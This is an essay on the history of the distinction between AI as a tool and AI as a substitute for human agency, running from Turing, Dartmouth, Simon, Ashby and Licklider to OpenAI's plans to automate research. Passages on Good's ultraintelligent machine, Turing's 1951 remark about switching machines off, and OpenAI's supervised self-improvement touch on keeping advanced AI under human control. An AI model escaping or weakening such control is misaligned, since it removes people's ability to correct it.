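# AI as a Tool for People and AI as a Substitute for Human Agency: The History of a Distinction

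## What tool, agent and substitute mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that otherwise take human thought, such as planning a route, reading a scan or answering a letter. Since the 1950s, the people who build and study these systems have disagreed about what they are for. Some have wanted machines that extend what people can do, while others have wanted machines that act in people's place, or have feared that such machines would arrive even if nobody wanted them. Writers often reduce this disagreement to a choice between AI as a tool and AI as a substitute.

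The short version of the distinction combines three contrasts. The first is whether a system advises a person or acts itself. The second is whether a machine helps people with their work or takes it over. The third is whether people keep the authority to make decisions or give it up. Someone who calls a system "just a tool" may have any of these in mind, and settling one often doesn't settle the others.

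### Three contrasts

Take how the system works. A tool is a system that produces results for a person, who decides whether and how to act on them. An agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. A program that lists flights is a tool, and a program that picks one and pays for it is an agent. Holden Karnofsky drew the same line for advanced AI, in a passage that the essay *Tools versus agents* quotes, between a "tool AI" that reports the best action and an "agent AI" that executes it. (Engineers also use "tool" for any software that an agent calls on, such as a web browser. That usage has nothing to do with the contrast.)

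Automation means having a machine perform a task in place of a person. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) uses nearly the same definition, taken from the Oxford English Dictionary, in which devices replace human labour. Augmentation means using a machine to raise what a person can do while that person stays involved. A substitute is a system that does work or makes decisions that a person otherwise would have, so automation produces substitutes by definition, at least for the task being automated.

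The computer scientist Gerhard Fischer, in *A Research Framework Focused on AI and Humans*, describes replacing workers and complementing them as two forces that have existed side by side throughout history. Fischer prefers complementing workers but does not treat automation as a loss in itself. A robot that looks for hidden bombs spares somebody a dangerous job, and few people mind a machine checking their sums. Fischer sees a problem when automation turns people into button pushers and takes the meaning out of work they would have liked to do themselves.

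Human agency means people's capacity to set their own ends, make their own decisions and have those decisions take effect. Delegation means giving a system authority to act on one's behalf within limits. The two are compatible, since the delegate carries out a decision the person has made. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, offers a usable test of when people have ceded authority rather than delegated it. If an owner sets an agent's goals and can still revoke or override them, the agent is a delegate, however long it runs without help. If nobody holds such authority over the agent, people have ceded authority, even if somebody owns the machine. The test works well for formal authority but less well for practical authority. An owner may keep the right to override a system but never be able to use it, because the decisions come too fast or nobody understands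 them.

### What engineers and philosophers mean by "agent"

In engineering, calling something an agent implies very little about it. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook, define an agent as anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as motors or a screen. A function that maps everything an agent has perceived so far to an action fully describes its behaviour. Their simplest example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, which sucks if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. They concede that even a pocket calculator fits, as an agent that chooses to display "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =", though they think this description hardly helps anyone understand calculators. They treat the concept as a way to analyse systems, not as a way to divide the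 world into agents and non-agents. Another textbook chapter, *Agents and Environments*, counts a worm, a lamp and a corporation as agents.

Policy definitions include more conditions. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, defines AI agents in *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools as needed to reach specific goals, and adapt to changing circumstances. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents by their autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, so a narrow assistant and a general-purpose system get very different profiles. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) finds that researchers have disagreed about the word's meaning since its early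 days in AI, and cites a 1980 work that applied it to systems working symbiotically with humans, which is close to the opposite of a substitute.

Philosophers usually mean something far more demanding by "agent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* sets out the standard view, on which an agent is a being that can act intentionally, and acting intentionally is closely tied to acting for a reason. If someone turns on a light and unknowingly alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is still something they did, because the same event was intentional under the description "turning on the light". A motion sensor that switches on the same light also alerts the burglar, but unless it has intentions, it did not act in this sense under any description.

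Whether any AI system has intentions depends on what one thinks intentions are. On the most widely held theory, an action is intentional if beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way. Daniel Dennett held that it is appropriate to ascribe such states to a thing when doing so helps to predict its behaviour, and on that view there is no obvious obstacle to intentional agency in a machine. Realists about the mind require the right internal states with the right contents, and it is far from obvious that a machine can have these. Some philosophers also describe a "minimal agency", which requires no mental representation and which even bacteria have, but they tie it to metabolism, which excludes computers. The definition of an agent in an AI textbook, by contrast, can include even a lamp.

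The difference between the philosophical and engineering senses of "agent" matters most for blame. The philosophical sense is tied to debates about free will and moral responsibility, but an engineer who calls a trading program an agent makes no claim about either. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) makes this point to software engineers, whose talk of "agentic" systems seems to settle more than it does. A system that chooses and carries out actions without step-by-step approval may or may not have a mind, and who is legally responsible for its actions is a separate question.

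The term "human agency", by contrast, draws on more demanding philosophical accounts. Harry Frankfurt argued that persons differ from other agents because they care about their own motives, wanting to have some of their desires and to be without others. Michael Bratman looked to the lasting policies by which people govern themselves. Setting one's own ends is something of this kind, and an AI agent can book a flight without any of it. Since the two kinds of agency differ, people do not necessarily lose theirs as machines gain the other. They may lose it, but that claim needs a separate argument.

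### Autonomy as a matter of degree

"Autonomy", like "agent", has many meanings. The most useful one for distinguishing a tool from a substitute is how far a system acts without human instruction or approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a scale from high autonomy, where the agent decides and acts on its own, to low autonomy, where it often pauses for approval.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that developers can choose where a system sits on this scale separately from how capable it is. In their running example, a user wants to understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. With the same model and software, developers can have the agent suggest search queries while the user plans and does the research, or have it draft the plan, do the reading and consult the user along the way. Feng and colleagues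 also distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the range of things a system is able to do. A program that can only call a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

"Autonomy" has two other meanings, which cause confusion. Russell and Norvig say that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own perceptions. Their example is a dung beetle that goes through the motions of plugging its nest after someone has taken away the ball of dung. The beetle would still score high on a scale that measures autonomy by lack of supervision, because nobody supervises it. Lawyers use "autonomy" to mean self-government. This is one reason SAE International declines to call any car autonomous, since it says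 that even the most advanced driving systems "obey the commands of users".

### Where the contrasts come apart

A calculator is one of the clearest examples of a tool, since it gives a number and a person decides what to do with it. But well into the twentieth century, "computer" was the name of a job. People, many of them women, calculated tables for navigation, astronomy and artillery until machines took over the work. The machines augmented the work of the astronomer who needed a table and automated the work of the person who used to calculate it, so whether they were tools or substitutes depends partly on whose work one considers. Even the human computers were not all simply replaced, since six of them became the first programmers of ENIAC, the early electronic computer at the University of Pennsylvania. Little authority passed to the machines, because the job had involved so little discretion.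 In 1950, Alan Turing described the human computer as somebody who follows fixed rules and has no authority to deviate from them in any detail.

The pattern is nearly reversed with a hired assistant. An executive who says "get me to Geneva by Tuesday" does not approve each phone call; the assistant chooses the flight, the hotel and the order in which to ring people. The assistant is an agent, and also a substitute, because the executive would otherwise have spent the morning making these arrangements. But the executive chose the end, can change it, and now gets more of what they decided on done, so their agency has grown. It would shrink if the assistant began deciding which invitations the executive ought to accept and stopped mentioning the rest. The limits of the delegation could shift like this without any change in how the assistant works.

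Software agents can be in the same position. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) notes that an agentic system in medicine may still be a supportive tool in some situations, much like the conventional software that helps clinicians make decisions.

### A journey across a city

Navigation gives a case in which one can change the system a little at a time and watch each contrast respond.

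| System | How it works | What happens to the work | Who decides the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route-finder that displays options | Advises | Augments driving, automates map-reading | The driver |
| Car that drives to a chosen place | Acts | Automates driving | The passenger |
| System that decides where the passenger should go | Acts, or only issues instructions | Automates the choice of destination, perhaps also the driving | A dispatcher who can override it, or nobody |

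The route-finder is mostly an easy case of augmentation, because the driver picks one of the routes or ignores them all. But the software also automates the map-reading. SAE International treats the choice of route as the user's own even when navigation software partly automates it. Fischer asks whether people who rely on such software will lose important geographical knowledge. If they do, they will still choose the route but be less able to choose it without the software.

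The driverless car is an agent because it steers, brakes and changes lanes without anyone approving each manoeuvre. SAE International divides driving into operational, tactical and strategic effort. Operational effort covers split-second corrections to steering and braking, tactical effort covers things like choosing a speed and deciding when to overtake, and strategic effort is deciding whether, when and where to go. The car does all the operational and tactical work and leaves the strategic part to the passenger. In Russell and Norvig's sketch of an automated taxi, the passenger does this part by requesting a destination with a keyboard or microphone. Someone who cannot drive, such as a blind person, may then be able to go out without asking anyone for a lift, so the car increases the passenger's agency even though it completely replaces the driver.

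If the system also picks the destination, someone outside the car may still control the decision. SAE International allows for ride-hailing and delivery fleets in which software selects destinations according to purposes a dispatcher has defined. The person in the car no longer makes the decision, but it remains under human control as long as the dispatcher can take it back. A system can also take the decision away from someone without driving. For example, a firm could use a screen to tell couriers where to go next and dismiss those who disobey. The screen only displays text, as the route-finder does, but it is no longer a tool for the courier, who has lost the decision about where to go.

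Before arguing about a particular system, it helps to know which contrast is at stake. A designer who makes software wait for approval has decided how it works, but may have done little to protect the user's authority if the user approves everything without reading it. Workers who want to know whether a system will take their jobs learn little from a promise that it only gives results to a person, since calculators also only gave results and still replaced people who did arithmetic for a living. Courts and legislators deciding who should answer for a decision will probably learn more by finding out who set the goal and who could have stopped the system than by asking whether the system counts as an agent.

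## What the founders of AI research set out to build

The founders of AI research took human thinking as their standard and tried to work out how a machine could match it. Alan Turing did this, as did Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the field's first working programs. "A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence," which gave the field its name in 1955, set the same goal. People who want AI to remain a tool sometimes claim that the founders saw machines as amplifiers of human ability and that later developers lost sight of this, but that claim is mostly wrong about the founders. They wrote much less about who would use such machines, so their work is also poor evidence that they wanted to displace people.

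### Turing's imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too vague to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He expected that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questions.

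The imitation game would be a poor test of a tool, because the interrogator only judges the machine and has no work for it to help with. The qualities that make a computer useful can count against it in the game. Turing remarked that slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic would at once give away a man pretending to be a machine. A machine pretending to be a man could likewise be given away by its speed and accuracy. In one of his sample exchanges, a player asked to add 34,957 and 70,764 waits about thirty seconds and answers 105,621, which is wrong by a hundred. The delay and the error would be faults in a calculator, but they help the player pass as human.

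Turing acknowledged that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and so lose the imitation game unfairly. He called this objection very strong, and his only reply was that it need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. Success in the game would therefore be evidence of intelligence and failure would prove little, but neither result would show whether the machine helped people.

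Turing planned to build such a machine by writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. The machine would learn partly from rewards and punishments and partly by obeying orders in a symbolic language. Turing expected its teacher to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, whereas someone who uses a computer for calculation wants a clear picture of its state at every step. He ended by hoping that machines would "eventually compete with men in all purely intellectual fields". This describes machines as competitors rather than amplifiers of human ability, though his first example of such a field was chess, and he was probably thinking of performance rather than the labour market.

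### The Dartmouth proposal

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a grant application. In August 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that ten people could spend two months studying the subject at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), they conjectured that researchers could in principle describe "every aspect of learning or any other feature of intelligence" precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted machines that could use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve the kinds of problems "now reserved for humans".

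They listed seven topics:

1. **Automatic computers.** Existing machines might be too slow and too small to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but the authors thought the main obstacle was that nobody knew how to write programs that made full use of them.
2. **Language.** A large part of human thought may consist of manipulating words according to rules, including rules of conjecture.
3. **Neuron nets.** The problem was how to arrange a set of hypothetical neurons so that they form concepts.
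4. **The size of a calculation.** A machine can solve some problems by trying every possible answer in turn, which is wasteful. To do better, researchers need a way to measure how efficient a calculation is.
5. **Self-improvement.** A truly intelligent machine would probably do something that deserves this name.
6. **Abstractions.** The authors wanted to classify them and describe how a machine could form them from sensory and other data.
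7. **Randomness and creativity.** Creative thinking may differ from merely competent thinking by a dose of randomness, under the guidance of intuition.

None of these topics concerns a person who uses the machine. The paper does not discuss how someone would ask the machine a question, judge its answer or decide whether to act on it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks points out that the paper also never describes what human intelligence is or argues that machines can have it.

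The four men's attached research plans are more specific but have the same general aim. Minsky wanted a machine that would build an abstract model of its surroundings and try out solutions inside the model before experimenting on the world. Such a machine is closer to an agent than to a tool, because it chooses and carries out its own experiments. Shannon proposed to start with models of the brain in very simple environments and work up to proving theorems, writing music and playing chess. McCarthy hoped to design a language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to itself, and then to program a machine to learn to play games well. Rochester asked how to make a machine show originality. McCarthy and his colleagues described the whole problem as making a machine behave in ways "that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving".

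The proposal still left open whether machines would help people or replace them. A simulation reproduces how something works or behaves, and people can put it to many uses. A mathematician might use a theorem-proving machine, choosing the theorems and building on the proofs, or the machine might leave the mathematician with nothing to do. The phrase "now reserved for humans" commits the authors to automation only in the narrow sense of having machines do what only people had done before, and not to any view about who should control the machines or benefit from them.

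### Newell and Simon's programs

Newell and Simon added four pages to the Dartmouth plans in March 1956. With the programmer J. C. Shaw they wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that looks for proofs in symbolic logic. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) describe giving it the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, the treatise on logic by Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell, and then the first 52 theorems of the book's second chapter to prove. The program proved 38 of them, about half of these in less than a minute each. Their best method for searching every possibility would have taken hundreds or thousands of years to find proofs that the Logic Theorist found in minutes. The program was faster because it used heuristics, rules of thumb that steer a search towards promising steps. Its makers believed that people also use heuristics.

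Newell and colleagues then varied which earlier theorems the program had in memory. With all of them, it proved Theorem 2.12 in about ten seconds. With none, it failed. When given a single useful one as a hint, it succeeded in fifteen minutes. People also find a problem easier after the right preparatory steps, and the researchers took this as a sign that the program solved problems in a human way. The evidence was only qualitative, since nobody had yet compared the program in detail with people working on the same problems. The researchers also admitted that they had written it to prove theorems, not fitted it to human data.

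Newell and colleagues thought a program could explain a person's behaviour much as a differential equation explains a circuit's. In one sense this made the Logic Theorist a tool, since a psychologist could have it print its intermediate steps and compare them with what a person said while solving a problem aloud. It helped the psychologist, but not the person whose thinking it imitated. Others soon took up this kind of research. According to the Social Science Research Council's *Simulation of Cognitive Processes*, the council appointed a committee in October 1957 on the use of computers to simulate human thinking, and the committee organised a training institute the following summer.

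Simon and Newell saw simulation as more than a method for psychologists. In a 1957 lecture, which Conversable Economist's *1957: When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes, they announced that the world now had "machines that think, that learn, and that create". They expected that within "a visible future" these machines would be able to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind had.

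### Simon's forecast and his argument about jobs

In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, Simon predicted that in "much less than twenty-five years" people would have the technical means of "substituting machines for any and all human functions in organizations". *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) quotes the passage. In a shorter, better-known version, machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". AGIRecord's *Herbert A. Simon* attributes this version to Simon's 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, while *This week in The History of AI* attributes it to an earlier book, *The New Science of Management Decision*. No such machines existed by the time he predicted.

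Simon nevertheless expected people to go on working because of comparative advantage, the principle that a group is most productive when each worker does the tasks at which they are relatively best, even if somebody else is better at all of them. He supposed that computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at dictation. An hour of computer time would then save a thousand hours of human work on arithmetic, but only a hundred on dictation. As long as computer time is limited and the two kinds of worker cost about the same, a firm does better to use the computer for arithmetic and hire people for dictation. Simon concluded that the share of bookkeepers among employees would fall and the share of stenographers would rise.

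He applied the same reasoning to managers. If computers are a hundred times faster than executives at making investment decisions and only ten times faster at handling employees' grievances, the computers will make the investments and the executives will handle the grievances. The executives keep their jobs but no longer decide where the money goes. A firm can use comparative advantage to divide up work, but not to determine whether people ought to keep certain decisions.

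The argument about jobs also has a gap. Comparative advantage guarantees that people will be relatively better at something, but not that the work will pay enough to live on. If computer time became very cheap, no firm would pay a stenographer much more than the price of having a computer take the same dictation. Simon made a separate argument about pay in his 1965 book, according to Digitopoly's *An old result on automation and wages* (2019). He argued that new technology should raise average wages if capital, such as machinery, becomes cheaper relative to consumer goods. Some workers could still lose even if the average rose.

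The economist Robert Heilbroner argued in a review of Simon's 1965 book that automation threatened to cause long-run unemployment or a glut of goods. Simon replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books in May 1966 that unemployment was below 4 per cent after half a century of rapid technological change, and that economic institutions, not technology, determine how many people have work. He called automation a "bogeyman" that distracted people from real problems such as poverty and nuclear weapons.

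### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, went beyond the idea of matching human thought. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) describes a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and people would soon fall far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, but only if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo's *Why a Superintelligent Machine May Be the Last Thing We Ever Invent* points out that later writers often leave out this condition when they quote him. They also tend to leave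 out his opening sentence, where he wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early.

Good had been blunter in a 1959 report, which Pablo Stafforini quotes. He predicted that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. This might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and Good thought the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In his view, machines could replace all human labour and still be servants, without taking over authority.

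Good's condition requires people to trust the machine before they have it under control, however, because they are supposed to learn how to control it by asking it. Turing doubted that control would be enough. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes his 1951 warning that even if people could keep thinking machines "in a subservient position", perhaps by switching them off when it mattered, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". Good and Turing still wanted people to stay in charge, while some later AI researchers expected machines to succeed humanity and did not mind.

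### Where the founders did write about aids

The Dartmouth proposal comes closest to supporting the amplifier view in Rochester's research plan, though the evidence there is weak. The plan mentions a programmer who is annoyed when slightly contradictory rules confuse the machine, and a mathematician with a problem too messy to solve directly. The mathematician has a machine run a few thousand random experiments and uses the results to decide what to leave out of the calculation. He is using a computer to think better, which is augmentation. But Rochester brings up the method because it was the nearest thing so far to originality in a machine, and he wanted machines to go further. He hoped that randomness would help a machine overcome "the shortsightedness and prejudices of the programmer".

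At the end of his 1961 survey *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Minsky looked forward to time-sharing, which lets many people use one large computer at once and get quick replies. He thought it would allow researchers to build what he called "thinking aids", and he expected systems that combined people and machines to play a large part in the field's progress, perhaps the leading part for a while. McCarthy had proposed a time-sharing system at MIT in 1959. So two of the four men who proposed the Dartmouth workshop did care about people working closely with computers. Even so, Minsky presented the thinking aids as a stage on the way to artificial intelligence.

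Simon is harder to place, because his argument from comparative advantage has people and computers working side by side. *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a RAND Corporation paper, similarly argues that once programmers have solved the technical problems, the choice between a person and a computer for a task depends more on economic and other consequences than on feasibility. But in both arguments, the person and the computer are alternative ways of getting a task done. Langlois distinguishes a tool, which amplifies a skill that a person applies directly to a task, from a machine, which takes over the task and leaves people to tend, maintain or design the machine. A carpenter builds a house with tools, for example, but a machine makes the plywood. Simon's computers are mostly machines in this sense. His view of the field's purpose did not change much in later life. In a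 talk reported in *Creative Computing* (1983), he described AI as an effort to program computers to do the clever things that people do when they think.

Shannon and McCarthy also edited *Automata Studies* (1956), which included a chapter by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby on how to amplify intelligence. Ashby's name is on the Dartmouth mailing list as well. The founders of AI research clearly knew of Ashby's idea, but editing his chapter doesn't show that they agreed with it.

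### The same standard at OpenAI

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, still defines its goal by comparison with people. Its 2018 charter describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The charter compares machines with people at paid work rather than in conversation, as Turing did, so a system doesn't have to talk or reason like a person to qualify, and the objection that Turing found so strong doesn't apply. But the charter's standard is closer to substitution than his was, because an employer who can buy better work from a machine at a lower price has a reason to stop paying a person for it. Like the Dartmouth proposal, the charter describes what a system can do. It adds that AGI should benefit all of humanity, but its definition doesn't cover how the benefits would reach people whose work had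 lost its market value.

OpenAI is also trying to automate its own research. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, reported that the company announced in an October 2025 livestream that it aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028. The Information attributes the more exact date of March 2028 to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had its automated intern and repeated the March 2028 date for the researcher.

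By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of work from AI agents for every day of human labour. People still set the research priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or release a system. They also had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. For most researchers this is still augmentation, because they remain involved and get more done, even though agents have taken over many of their tasks. An automated researcher would take over much more of the job. OpenAI wants it to work "under human supervision", a role for people that the Dartmouth proposal never mentioned.

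That supervision would have to extend to AI systems that help build their successors. In 1955, McCarthy and colleagues wrote three sentences about self-improvement and thought that researchers could probably study it in the abstract. OpenAI now treats it as a practical goal, but concedes that it does not yet know how to achieve full self-improvement safely.

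## Machines as amplifiers and partners of human thought

The idea that computers should extend human thought came mostly from people outside AI's founding group. W. Ross Ashby, the British psychiatrist whose chapter Shannon and McCarthy had edited, argued that a machine could multiply a person's intelligence as an engine multiplies muscle power. J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who had moved into computing, wanted people and computers to work through problems together. Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), wanted to redesign all the tools people think with, from vocabulary to office equipment.

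Ashby, Licklider and Engelbart had less in common than later writers tend to suggest by treating them as a single tradition opposed to the Dartmouth proposal's plan to simulate intelligence. Ashby's amplifier can do most of its work unsupervised, and Licklider expected machines to take over most thinking eventually. Engelbart came closest to augmentation in today's sense, but even he looked to AI research for guidance.

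### Ashby's amplifier

Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, began with ordinary amplifiers, which take in a little of something and emit a lot, but rarely by enlarging what went in. A crane driver's effort only moves a control handle, while coal or oil supplies the power that lifts the load. Ashby joked that the most basic amplifier is a boy whose father does his heavy lifting. A crane doesn't really amplify anything, as the engineer who designs it would point out, but a manager with a ship to unload is right to treat it as if it did.

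Ashby then argued that solving a problem is largely, perhaps entirely, a matter of selection. The reader of a puzzle book must select the number of apples in John's sack, or one arrangement of letters, from all the possibilities. Intelligence tests mostly measure how well a child selects the right word or a sensible path. Ashby therefore thought that "intellectual power" may be equivalent to "power of appropriate selection", and that anyone who can amplify selection can amplify intellect.

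Selection can be measured in bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities. Picking one item out of N takes log₂ N bits, so picking one card from a pack of 52 takes about 5.7. If someone narrows the pack down by 2 bits and then by 3, the remaining 0.7 must still come from somewhere, though the source doesn't much matter. Ashby called this supplementation. In one of his examples, a husband decides that the new car must cost less than £1,000 and leaves the rest to his wife, who narrows the choice to two models and tosses a coin. Supplementation has a limit as strict as the conservation of energy, because the whole selection can never exceed the sum of its parts.

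A chemist, for example, could gain from this when looking for one compound in a library of 1,048,576. That number is 2²⁰, so picking one compound takes 20 bits. The chemist doesn't know which compound it is, but has a machine that holds measurements of them all and offers eight tests. The chemist chooses a test that only one compound happens to pass. Choosing one test from eight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The machine applies the test to every compound and returns the one that passes, so the chemist has put in 3 bits and got back a selection of 20 bits.

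The other 17 bits came from the measurements in the machine. They help the chemist, but they don't add 17 bits of control. With eight tests, the chemist can get at most eight different results from that library, however big it is, and the compounds' properties determine what those results are.

Somebody also had to build the machine. If the design took 1,000 bits and the machine saves 17 bits per search, the total saving first exceeds the design effort on the fifty-ninth search, assuming a fresh library each time. Ashby did a similar calculation for a water bath whose temperature needs correcting 100 times a day, or 36,500 one-bit decisions a year. An owner who can make a thermostat using 1,000 bits of selection gets back about 36 times as much in a year.

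The amount of selection is a poor guide to how long it takes. Ashby imagined looking for one particular atom in the visible universe. A machine that checked a million atoms a second would need so many centuries that the number would not fit across the page. A searcher who could ask which half of the universe the atom was in, then which half of that half, and so on, at one question a second, would find it in just over four minutes. But this only works if the searcher can test a whole group at once. The chemist's machine has to test compounds one by one, and a person who noticed how to sort them into families would contribute a lot that the 3 bits don't measure.

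Krippendorff's short dictionary entry *Intelligence Amplification* describes Ashby's amplifier as two linked systems, one that generates possible courses of action and one that selects those that meet an external criterion. People contribute intelligence by choosing the criterion and building the machine, and they need not know all the alternatives. The generating system can be quite mindless. TIME's *Intelligence Amplifier*, a news report on the chapter that Shannon and McCarthy published, quotes Ashby's remark that any random sequence will contain all the answers if it is long enough.

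Whoever supplies the criterion may do most of the thinking or very little of it, depending on how hard the criterion was to find. Anyone can say what counts as opening a combination lock, so a machine that finds the combination has done nearly all the work. But if the task is to divide an inheritance fairly among four children, working out what counts as fair is most of the problem, and the search that follows may be trivial. Bits measure how many possibilities a selector rules out, not how much understanding that required.

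Ashby knew that delegating a job can save nothing. An index to his journals at ashby.info summarises one entry as "Briefing a deputy calls for the same capacity as doing the job oneself." Delegating helps when the deputy can learn things without the person's help. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he gives the example of twenty men who have to keep two thousand rooms at a constant temperature and humidity. They can't adjust that many controls by hand, but they may be able to maintain two thousand air-conditioners. Each air-conditioner gets its information directly from its own room.

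It also acts without a mechanic's approval, which makes it an agent rather than a tool. Ashby's idea covers both tools and agents, because he was interested in how much regulation people got for their effort, regardless of whether anyone looked at the results before they took effect. He even asked whether people could build a regulator "of much more than human capacity" to deal with the ills of society. The people who set its goals might fairly call such a machine an amplifier, though everyone else would see it as more like a government.

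Nor did cybernetics and AI develop separately. The notebook *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* lists Herbert Simon among the people whom Ashby influenced.

### Licklider's partnership

The user of Ashby's amplifier can state a test and leave the machine to work, but Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, wanted the user to keep working with the computer. He borrowed the word "symbiosis" from biology, where it means two unlike organisms living in close association. His example was the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, whose larva feeds inside the fig. Neither can survive without the other, and he hoped that human brains and computers would form a similarly close partnership.

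The computers of 1960 were no use for this. A programmer had to foresee every alternative in advance, and if an unforeseen one arose, the computer stopped. Licklider thought that many people need help earlier, while they are still working out what the question is. They also need it faster. He described a commander who tries to direct a battle by formulating a problem today, spending tomorrow with a programmer and waiting until next week for 47 seconds of calculation. The result is a sheet of paper twenty feet long that only suggests a tactic worth simulating. (Company presidents were in less of a hurry. He expected them to take up symbiosis only as a hobby, since business usually leaves time for briefings.)

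Licklider's main evidence came from observing himself. In the spring and summer of 1957, he recorded what he did during the hours he regarded as work. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He searched for information, did calculations, plotted graphs and told an assistant how to plot others. To compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise, he spent several hours converting their figures, because no two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way. He then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He was embarrassed to find that he had also been choosing his projects largely by how much clerical work they involved.

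The 85 per cent figure comes from Licklider's record of his own work, with no independent observer. He knew that the sample was inadequate, hoped that he was not typical, and noticed early on that the main thing he did was keep records. He also treated preparation and thinking as separate activities, though someone who plots a graph by hand may notice an odd point that they would miss if a machine did the plotting. But his argument depends only on the more modest claim that skilled people spend a lot of time on work that a machine could do faster, which was surely true of scientists in 1957.

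In Licklider's division of labour, people set the goals, form hypotheses, ask the questions, choose the criteria and judge the results. They might recall, for example, that somebody did relevant work in about 1947 and which journal it might be in. They also step in when something very unlikely happens or the program has no routine for the case. The computer turns hypotheses into models and tests them against data, runs simulations, draws graphs and looks up information. It also makes elementary evaluations of proposed actions when there is enough information for a formal statistical analysis. Licklider gave it a "clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern recognition, but that was a judgement about the machines he knew, and the idea of symbiosis does not depend on it.

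Licklider expected the two roles to blur in practice. If a person and a computer both find relevant precedents, and the computer then recommends what the person was already inclined to do, it is hard to say which of them made the decision. He pointed out that SAGE, the American air-defence network, already suggested courses of action. He also wanted people to instruct computers as they instruct each other, by stating a goal instead of listing every step. People set out from Boston for Los Angeles, for example, without planning every detail of the route. A computer that can devise its own procedure for reaching a goal makes some of the choices its programmer used to make, so it has moved some way from tool towards agent, even if a person still judges what it produces.

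Licklider placed symbiosis between two other arrangements. In the first, which he called "mechanically extended man" after a 1954 paper by J. D. North, the person supplies all the initiative and direction, and the machine only extends an arm or an eye, as a telescope does. The second arises when engineers try to automate a system completely and fail. Its operators do whatever proved infeasible to automate, and are there "more to help than to be helped". Licklider called such systems semi-automatic and refused to count them as symbiotic, recognizing that a machine doesn't necessarily aid people just because they are involved in its work.

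Still, his partnership is more like a semi-automatic system than it first appears. His list of what people do in a symbiosis includes handling rare events and filling gaps in the program, which are also typical jobs for the operators of a system that fell short of full automation. The difference is that people in a symbiosis also guide the line of thought. If computers get better at forming hypotheses and judging results, a partnership could become a semi-automatic system without anyone deciding that it should.

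Licklider wrote that symbiosis between people and computers was "probably not the ultimate paradigm". To avoid an argument with enthusiasts for AI, he was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He was impressed that a program by Herbert Gelernter already proved geometry theorems about as fast as Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left 5 years to develop symbiosis and 15 to use it, though he added that the 15 might be 10 or 500. He thought those years should be the most exciting in intellectual history.

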